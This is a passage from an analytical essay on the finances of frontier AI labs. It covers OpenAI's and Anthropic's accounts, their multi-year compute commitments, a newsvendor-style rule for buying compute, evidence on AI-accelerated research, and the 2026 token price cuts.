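Amodei's other argument is that AI will have only a few suppliers, perhaps three or four, as cloud computing does. Newcomers would need enormous capital and rare skills, and their entry would lower the profits that attracted them. He cited the Cournot model, in which each company decides how much to supply given what its rivals supply, and the price settles above the cost of serving customers. With n identical companies, the gross margin is 1/(n·e), where e is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. Three companies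 would earn a 33% margin if e is 1, and 17% if e is 2.

Those margins are above zero, as Amodei said, but they may not cover the cost of training. By the rule above, labs that use half their compute for training need a margin above 50%. Three identical labs would reach it only if e were below two-thirds, meaning that customers react little to prices. Amodei's partial answer is that models differ more than cloud services do, for example in coding and style, and companies selling different products can charge more. But he also expects labs to compete by raising their research budgets, as John Sutton's theory would predict. A handful of labs could then each earn good margins and spend all of the money on the next model.

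Patel raised two more doubts. Labs can charge high prices only while their models are better than the alternatives, so he thinks their profits depend on continual progress. He also pointed out that few technologies spread as quickly as advances in AI methods. Amodei rejected the first point, citing other industries where a few companies earn moderate profits. He partly accepted the second, saying that if AI models could build new models on their own, that ability might spread through the whole economy and leave no company with a lasting advantage.

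Amodei is right that a lab can lose money while its models are profitable. Company accounts can show whether the models already on sale have earned back what they cost, but not yet whether he is right that profits will follow, because that claim is a forecast of how rivals will behave.

### OpenAI's accounts

The best figures for OpenAI come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Ed Zitron is a critic of the AI industry, but he worked from audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified the documents. For the first quarter of 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, relays figures that The Information found in documents for OpenAI's shareholders. The table gives both sets of figures in billions of dollars. The percentages for 2024 and 2025, and the sales and administration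 figure for the first quarter of 2026, are calculated from the other lines.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 5.7 |
| Cost of revenue (mostly running models) | 2.65 | 7.50 | 3.5 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 8.6 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 2.02 | 7.30 | 2.9 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 9.3 |

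A rough way to test whether a lab's models make money is to assume that each year's research produces the models sold the following year. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024. In 2025 it earned $5.57 billion after the cost of running its models, or 0.71 times its 2024 research spending. A multiple below 1 means the models lose money, and in Amodei's example the multiple is 3. Meanwhile, research spending grew about 2.5 times. By this test, OpenAI's losses come both from developing the next generation of models and from a current generation that has not earned back its research cost.

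This is a harsh test, because a research budget also pays for salaries, failed experiments and work that will help later models. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main compute supplier, $10.59 billion for research, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training. That was 55% of the research budget. If the share was the same in 2024, research compute cost about $4.3 billion that year. OpenAI's 2025 gross profit of $5.57 billion would cover that, but not the researchers' pay as well.

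The test is also generous because it leaves out selling costs. OpenAI lost money even before research spending. Its revenue fell short of the cost of running models, sales, marketing and administration by $1.0 billion in 2024, $1.7 billion in 2025 and $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Some marketing is an investment too, since it wins customers who may stay for years. But a lab that lost money only because of the cost of its next model would make a profit before research spending.

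Treating research as an investment shrinks OpenAI's loss but doesn't remove it. If OpenAI had charged its 2024 research bill against 2025 revenue and held the 2025 bill over to 2026, its 2025 operating loss would have been about $9.5 billion instead of $20.9 billion. The $19.2 billion it spent on research in 2025 will be harder to recover. Even with quarterly revenue of $10 billion, which it reached in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would need about five quarters at a 39% margin to earn that back, a long time for a model to stay competitive.

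The trend is mixed. The gross margin in the first quarter of 2026 was higher than the 33% of a year earlier but lower than the 43% for all of 2025. Between the first and third quarters, the operating loss fell from $1.63 to about $1.35 per dollar of revenue, but the total loss grew from $9.3 billion to about $13.5 billion.

News reports gave OpenAI's 2025 net loss as either $60.4 billion or $38.5 billion, and both figures are correct. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a $41.55 billion charge for revaluing investors' rights to shares, the kind of charge that also increased Anthropic's net loss. Interest and other small items reduced the total by about $2.1 billion, leaving a group net loss of $60.35 billion. Accountants then divided that loss among the group's owners, assigning $21.82 billion to outsiders with stakes in parts of the group, listed as "noncontrolling" interests,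 and the remaining $38.53 billion to OpenAI itself. The other owners still bear their part of the costs, although Zitron describes this step as removing costs.

Neither figure helps much in judging whether the models make money, because both include the revaluation. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that such a charge mirrors a gain for the investors who hold the rights. Amazon, for example, recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares.

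### Anthropic's accounts

Amodei told Patel in February that a lab's profits could swing widely from year to year, and that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if its revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third.

In its prospectus, Anthropic measures its progress by "compute efficiency", its revenue divided by its spending on compute and infrastructure. It reported a ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter. The revenue and compute costs in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) confirm that ratio, but only for that quarter. For the first half of the year, the ratio works out to 1.82, using the compute costs in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The table combines these reports with Sacra's figures, in billions of dollars except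 for the ratio.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | +0.97 |
| First half | 16.3 | 8.9 | 1.82 | −0.69 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.57 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | 18.8 | 1.77 | −1.26 |

Anthropic has still improved a lot since 2025. That year it earned roughly 62 cents per dollar of compute, and less than 70 cents even in the last quarter. OpenAI earned 76 cents that year for each dollar it paid Microsoft. Anthropic's accounts would have looked no better than OpenAI's then, so one bad year does not prove that a lab's models can't make money.

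The compute bill includes training as well as serving customers, so the ratio is not a gross margin, as Sacra points out. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts the margin at 85%. If that is the gross margin for the first half of 2026, serving customers cost about $2.4 billion of the $16.3 billion in revenue. In that case, nearly all of the other $6.5 billion spent on compute went to research and training.

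Those estimates allow the same test for Anthropic. Its first-half costs other than compute, including salaries, share pay and payments to partners, were about $8.0 billion. Subtracting those costs and the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers from revenue leaves about $5.8 billion. In six months, then, the models on sale earned back almost four-fifths of the roughly $7.4 billion Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, for both training and serving. The share would be higher if the costs excluded pay for researchers who were already working on the next models.

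This is close to the situation Amodei described. The models on sale left $5.8 billion, Anthropic used $6.5 billion of compute to develop new ones, and the difference is its $693 million operating loss. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even than the lab in his example because its revenue grew to 14 times that of the first half of 2025.

The gross margin comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because gross margin depends on what a company counts as a cost of serving customers. Anthropic's 85% margin is flattering if its cost of revenue excludes the cut that cloud providers take from its sales. A lab's margin also depends on how it classifies the cost of serving free chatbot users. Operating results include all these costs, and by that measure Anthropic still did far better. It lost 4 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI lost $1.63 per dollar in the first quarter.

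Anthropic was slightly below break-even over the first nine months of 2026, counting pay in shares and every other operating expense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half. Tully calculates that about $3.45 billion was left even after equipment purchases. But cash flow leaves out pay in shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stakes. Tully's adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion leaves it out too.

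By Amodei's formula, Anthropic moved away from profit in the third quarter, as compute spending rose by almost 80% and revenue by 47%. Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to the donation-matching charges and to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments. According to the amended prospectus that Rijo quotes, that compute costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. Paying 12% less for the short-term compute would have erased the quarter's operating loss.

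## Buying computing power before demand is known

A lab that runs short of compute can rent more at short notice, but at the kind of high price that pushed Anthropic into a loss in the third quarter of 2026. To pay less, it must sign a contract years ahead, when it can only guess how much compute its customers will want.

### Why the purchase comes first

Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so a lab choosing its compute in early 2026 was choosing it for 2027. Shortages make early orders more urgent. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2026 that suppliers could meet only about 70% of demand, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, a Chinese financial report by 鲍 and 张. Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI bring its first custom chip into use, expects the timing to depend on land, electricity and finished buildings.

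The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws enough electricity for a city the size of San Francisco, costs more than $50 billion to build, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei puts the annual cost of a gigawatt of compute at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion.

Once the capacity arrives, the lab can't easily change the total. It can only divide the chips between customers and research, and Amodei says that demand determines the split. If customers want more than the lab expected, chips move from research to customers and the lab earns more. If they want less, the spare chips go to research and the lab earns less. He therefore treats a profit as a sign that a lab underestimated demand, and a loss as a sign that it overestimated. But forecasting errors don't explain every lab's losses. A better forecast would not have prevented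 OpenAI's 2025 loss, because the company lost money even before research spending.

### What the contracts oblige a lab to pay

Anthropic must pay for its largest cloud contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion of these obligations in the prospectus that Anthropic amended in early November. Google's contract is the largest at $121.3 billion, ahead of Amazon's at $110.0 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver capacity, so a delay in opening a data centre also delays payment.

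A lab can also lease chips for a fixed term. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, because other companies raise the money to build by relying on its promise to pay. Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so Anthropic could owe money for electricity long after a chip lease ends and would need new chips to use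 it.

Some contracts let the lab leave early. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for compute at the Colossus data centres, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). The full term would cost about $45 billion, but at any moment Anthropic is committed to only about three months, or $3.75 billion. SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models at the same site, could also use the clause to take the capacity back.

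Other agreements set a maximum but no minimum. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimates that OpenAI's deal with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, is worth up to $22.4 billion but does not guarantee CoreWeave that revenue (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*).

Headline totals mix firm obligations with maximums. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX by late October. That total equals the $269.4 billion Anthropic then owed the three cloud providers plus $120.5 billion for SpaceX. But Forlini describes the $120.5 billion as the most Anthropic could spend under all its SpaceX deals through 2029. Unless the later deals dropped the 90-day clause, Anthropic could avoid spending much of it if demand collapsed.

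### The totals, and what each one counts

OpenAI's published total has moved up and down by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the figures measure different things. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, cited commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion by 2030. By July it expected to spend $750 billion, an increase meant to give its models an edge, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month gave a total of $856 billion. That figure covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from the change of definition, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

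| Lab | Date | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Commitments over about eight years |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for compute spending by 2030 |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | About $856 billion | Forecast for compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| OpenAI | July to December 2026 | About $750 billion | Forecast for compute spending by 2030 |
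| OpenAI | November 2026 | $614 billion | Moerdler's estimate of payments by 2030 under disclosed contracts |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | $180 billion | Forecast for renting servers through 2029 |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Up to $517 billion | Reporters' tally of deals over 11 months |
| Anthropic | 26 October 2026 | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases in the prospectus |
| Anthropic | 26 October 2026 | $750 billion to $800 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
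| Anthropic | 10 November 2026 | $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, to 2045 |

In December, OpenAI was still forecasting that it would spend $750 billion. Moerdler's lower figure covers only contracts that OpenAI or its partners have disclosed, and it assumes that all of them go ahead on schedule. He expects payments to peak at $184 billion in 2031, and including that year brings the total for the same contracts to almost $800 billion.

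Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments looks larger than OpenAI's total mainly because it covers a longer period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half of it, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. That equals nearly seven years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. OpenAI has committed more over roughly the same period, $614 billion. That equals about 15 years of revenue at its own pace, or 11 if it counted revenue the way Anthropic does.

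Anthropic's bet still requires a lot of growth. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter pace. After that, its payments average about $117 billion a year through the end of 2030. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic nearly broke even, with $1.77 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio, it would need about $207 billion a year in revenue, three times its third-quarter pace, and more if it signs further contracts.

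Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Kahn reports that they had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of service as of June 2026, roughly two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace. About 80% of first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by use, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make its revenue more certain but lower the price it gets for each token.

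### When revenue falls short

In Amodei's example, a lab splits $100 billion of compute evenly between research and customers and earns $150 billion in revenue, or three dollars for each dollar of compute that serves customers. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what happens at other levels of demand if the lab gives all its spare chips to researchers.

| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
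|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| 50 | 17 | 83 | −50 |

If revenue is $100 billion, a third less than expected, the lab makes no profit. Each further dollar of missing revenue adds a dollar of loss, because the compute bill stays the same, whereas a bakery that sells fewer loaves can buy less flour.

The danger is greater when a lab plans for rapid growth. Anthropic's annual revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Amodei told Patel that if this tenfold growth continued, annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the close of 2026 and ten times that, or $1 trillion, a year later. The company could therefore order $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027, a $5 trillion commitment over five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion,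 he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue instead grew fivefold each year, it would reach $250 billion, which is $750 billion a year less than the compute would cost.

Amodei calls this range of possible futures a "cone of uncertainty". In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*, he accuses unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or betting everything, on very optimistic assumptions. He said Anthropic wanted to buy only as much compute as it could pay for even if revenue came in at the 10th percentile of its forecast, a result it expected to beat nine times out of ten. He also told Patel that Anthropic had more room for error because its profit margins were better and its business customers were less fickle than consumers. The contracts Kahn describes weaken the claim about business customers, since a business that pays by use can leave as easily as a consumer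 can cancel a subscription.

Amodei was speaking as a competitor, and Anthropic's own commitments have since grown from a planned $180 billion to $900.9 billion. Its revenue also grew faster than he expected in February, when he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Tenfold growth from a $10 billion pace in January would have meant about $42 billion by mid-August, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Growth then slowed, with revenue rising 47% from the second quarter to the third. That is equivalent to 4.6-fold growth over a year, close to the rate that Amodei said would bankrupt a lab that had planned for tenfold.

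The big cloud companies can afford larger errors in forecasting demand. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, up to $185 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). Both have other profitable businesses that can cover the cost of data centres until customers arrive.

### A rule for how much to buy

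Shops face a simpler version of the problem. A newsagent has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one, and can't sell the leftovers the next day. Operations researchers call the standard solution the newsvendor rule.

Suppose a lab pays c for a unit of compute and earns p if it sells the unit's output to a customer. If it has already bought q units, one more is useful only if demand turns out higher than q. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is q or lower. The extra unit then brings in p·(1 − F(q)) on average and costs c for certain. The lab should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens when

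F(q) = 1 − c/p

The right-hand side is the gross margin, so a lab should buy enough compute to meet demand at the percentile of its forecast that equals that margin. In Amodei's example the margin is 67%, so the lab should buy up to the 67th percentile. With OpenAI's early 2026 margin of 39%, a lab should stop at the 39th.

Suppose a lab with enough compute is equally likely to have revenue anywhere between $50 billion and $250 billion next year. The lab with a 67% margin should buy enough compute to serve $183 billion of sales, well above the midpoint of $150 billion, while the lab with a 39% margin should buy enough for only $128 billion. If the range widens to between zero and $300 billion, the first lab should raise its capacity to $200 billion and the second should cut its capacity to $117 billion. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason for a low-margin lab to buy less compute, even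 if demand could be enormous, unless the lab expects its margin to rise before the compute arrives.

The rule ignores bankruptcy. It maximises average profit, so a dollar lost exactly offsets a dollar gained, but the average is no help to a lab that runs out of money. Amodei's 10th-percentile test addresses this danger. In the example, 10th-percentile revenue is $70 billion. If the lab has $60 billion in the bank, no other costs and no way to borrow, it can survive a one-year contract for $130 billion of compute. If revenue stays at $70 billion, it can afford only $90 billion a year on a three-year contract and $76 billion a year on a ten-year contract, because the same savings have to cover more bad years. The length of a contract can therefore matter as much as its price, which is why a 90-day exit clause is valuable.

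The rule also assumes that an unsold unit of compute is worthless. A newsagent throws away old papers, but a lab can use idle chips for research or rent them to someone else. If an unsold unit is worth v, the stopping point becomes

F(q) = (p − c)/(p − v)

If research on idle chips is worth half of what the chips cost, the lab with a 67% margin should buy enough to meet the 80th percentile of its demand forecast, and the lab with a 39% margin the 56th. As the value of that research approaches the cost of the chips, the percentile approaches 100 for both labs. Under this formula, a lab that believes research compute is worth at least what it costs has no reason to stop buying. But research brings in no revenue until it produces something customers buy, so the lab can still go bankrupt while holding chips it values highly.

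### The race for capability

Many people at the frontier labs think research compute is worth more than it costs, because they expect more compute to produce much more capable models. Patel pressed Amodei on this point. Amodei had predicted that within one to three years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", able to do the work of Nobel Prize winners. Patel said that if this were about to happen, he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute. He argued that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

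Amodei answered that revenue may arrive well after the technology. He was fairly confident of the technology, but thought trillions of dollars of revenue might take another one or two years, and conceivably five. If AI found a cure for every disease, companies would still have to make the drugs, run trials and satisfy regulators. Even Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach most people. A lab that ordered compute for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if genius-level AI arrived in mid-2028.

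He also said that nobody could supply that much compute. He estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this figure was roughly tripling each year, which would make it about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. On those figures, the industry as a whole was already heading for the level of spending Patel had in mind, though no single lab had committed to it.

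Patel thought Amodei's caution made more sense for someone who expected the geniuses in ten years. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions of dollars before 2030. His position is consistent only if a lab can't quickly turn its geniuses into cash by itself. If AI models could run profitable businesses with little help, slow adoption by other companies would matter much less.

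Their exchange about rivals helps explain why labs keep buying. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute was so much better than $300 billion. Patel replied that it was, if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He is counting on a rival failing before its lead in capability becomes decisive, but he offered no evidence that this would happen.

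The race gives labs two further reasons to sign early. Compute is scarce, so rivals can't have a gigawatt that one lab has reserved. A long contract that a lab must pay for regardless of demand also shows rivals that it won't back down, which helps in a game of chicken like the one in Sterman and colleagues' simulation. But this tactic fails if every lab uses it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have deterred the other. Parekh reports that OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, while Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the eleven months to September.

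### The hope that AI will speed up AI research

If AI models can do much of the work of improving AI, a lab can use spare chips to run more of them as researchers. The lab with the most compute might then pull further ahead with each generation of models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around automating AI research, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

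The best public evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models and took no payment from Anthropic for the work. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, an index of many benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

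Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the result. This matters for decisions about buying compute because it suggests that Anthropic gained more from using AI in its research than from bigger training runs. The AI assistants also need chips, but the finding does not directly show how much faster research would go with twice the compute.

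The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Well-defined tasks are also the ones on which AI is easiest to train and test. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the main conclusion. Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome that conclusion, since the assessment came out two weeks before the company's shares began trading.

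Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its work. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The lab's view may have changed as newer models came out, or the two statements may use different standards for what counts as a speed-up. The October account supports buying compute to train bigger models, as labs have done in the past, while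 the November account supports buying it to run AI researchers.

Faster research helps a lab pay its bills only if the lab stays ahead of its rivals. If every lab speeds up equally, customers get better models sooner, but each model has less time to earn back its cost.

### Whether revenue follows compute, and the cost of buying too little

OpenAI makes a more practical case for buying early. Friar, its finance chief, argued in a January 2026 post on the company's website that its revenue had grown in step with its compute and would have grown faster with more compute. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. According to 鲍 and 张, an unnamed person with knowledge of OpenAI's figures told the New York Times in September 2026 that the company was still very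 short of compute.

The correlation is real, but it would also appear if revenue came first, because a company with fast-growing sales can buy more compute. By Friar's figures, OpenAI had roughly $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt in all three years, which is at the bottom of Amodei's range for what a gigawatt costs. If revenue only keeps pace with compute, OpenAI will keep losing money on a larger scale. Its plans do not assume that revenue per gigawatt will improve much. Stan reports a forecast of $350 billion of revenue in 2030, or a little under $12 billion for each of the 30 gigawatts OpenAI plans to have by then. To make a profit, it would need gigawatts to cost less than Amodei estimates.

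Recent months fit the theory poorly. OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), but its revenue run rate did not grow over October and November. However, two months is a short period to judge by, and some of the new compute may have gone to research.

Labs can also lose money by buying too little compute. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that a lab without enough capacity could lose customers to its rivals. In his example, a lab loses two dollars of profit for each dollar of compute it fails to buy if a customer leaves as a result, but only one for each dollar of compute it doesn't need. Anthropic avoided losing some customers in the third quarter of 2026 by paying for expensive short-term compute, which made up about half of its compute bill for the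 quarter. It also warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs ahead of Anthropic's.

A lab should reserve less compute if it can always rent more at short notice at a price e below p. Running short then costs the lab only the premium over reserved compute, e − c, instead of the whole profit on the sale, so it should stop reserving at the 1 − c/e quantile of its demand forecast. With a 50% premium, it should reserve only up to the 33rd percentile and rent the rest as needed, however high its margin. If short-term compute costs twice as much as reserved compute, it should reserve up to the 50th percentile. Reserving up to a high percentile therefore makes sense only if the lab expects short-term compute to be very expensive or impossible to find.

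That was a reasonable fear while suppliers could meet only 70% of demand. But by late 2026, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rates keep falling, labs can wait longer before committing, and a lab that signed a long contract at the height of the shortage may pay more for compute than rivals that waited.

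## Prices, subsidies and whether customers stay

A lab that has signed contracts for years of compute needs customers who will still be paying when the bills come due. The value of a customer is m/(1+d−r), where m is the annual margin the lab earns from the customer, d is the discount rate, and r is the chance that the customer stays another year. In 2026, economists published large studies of how often AI customers leave, and the labs cut many of their prices by half or more.

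### How labs pay to win customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a free chatbot. Each company pays for every answer and hopes some users will come to rely on the product and subscribe.

A subscription can also be a subsidy, because the fee is usually flat and a heavy user can cost more to serve than the fee covers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all paying consumers in the United States are on plans that cost $30 a month or less. The heaviest users run coding agents, programs that use a model to write and test software over many steps. At each step the model rereads the conversation, and labs bill this "cached" text at a reduced rate. A long session might reread 50 million tokens, take in 1 million new ones and write half a million. At the September price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, that would cost a customer paying by the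 token $24. If Anthropic's reported 85% gross margin applied to that price, the session would cost the company about $3.60. Six such sessions a month would cost Anthropic more than a $20 subscription brings in, and one every working day would cost it about $75 a month.

Labs limit what subscribers can use through usage caps and narrower plans. In April 2026 some subscribers found that Anthropic's $20 plan no longer included Claude Code, its coding agent. After a backlash, the company said it was testing the change on a small share of users (Axios, *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*, 2026). Anthropic was also pushing business clients toward paying by use. Yumei Dou, who runs an AI investment firm, said in Lisa's *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (2026) that flat subscriptions are "squeezed from both sides" because close substitutes hold the price down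 while each customer uses more.

Businesses get other incentives. Amazon lets startups spend its promotional cloud credits on Claude, so they can build products on the model before they have to pay. OpenAI has offered free use of Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic's discounts instead require customers to commit to minimum spending over several years. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long contracts because of that commitment.

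Economists at the Toulouse School of Economics interpret the way labs charge for tokens as a growth strategy. They point out in *How should AI be priced?* that a uniform price per token maximises the total value of the service to buyers and seller together, whereas a company seeking immediate profit would charge different customers in different ways.

### The price cuts of 2026

Tokens became much cheaper between July and September 2026. The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens, taken from data scientist Max Woolf's timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The last column shows what the coding session described above would cost at those prices.

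| Date | Model | New input | Output | Cached input | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | $45.00 |
| 26 June | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | $9.00 |
| 24 July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | $42.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | $1.80 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month discount | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | $34.00 |
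| 1 September | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | $47.50 |
| 3 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | $85.00 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | $17.00 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | $0.85 |
| 22 September | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | $24.00 |
| 29 September | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | $12.00 |

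In about three months, the session in the table became 73% cheaper on Sol, 44% cheaper on Opus and 91% cheaper on Luna. Some of the biggest savings came from cuts to the cached rate, which gets little attention. Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's headline prices but cut the cached rate from $1.00 to $0.25, which made the same session 44% cheaper. Woolf's estimate that coding agents save 70% to 75% is right only if rereading makes up nearly the whole bill.

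*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released their cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Woolf reads the sequence as tit for tat. A price cut does not have to hurt a lab's margin, since models also become cheaper to run. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less compute than Opus 5.

Cheaper tokens could still raise revenue if customers used many more of them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when a seller cuts its price by 1%, use of the model through that seller rises by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase comes from buyers switching from other sellers of the same model, so total use probably rises less when every seller cuts its price.

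Spending by American businesses in October fits their estimate. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments through Ramp, a corporate card and expense company where Kharazian is the lead economist. The average price of a token fell 21% in a month, while token spending rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, so businesses must have used roughly 28% more tokens for almost the same money. Unless each token also became cheaper to serve, a lab with $100 of revenue and $40 of serving costs would then spend about $51 on serving, and its gross profit would fall from $60 to $49. The labs did better in the months before. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a web-hosting company that routes customers' requests to many labs' models, where total spending rose between April and October even though the cost per token fell 57%.

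### How often consumers leave

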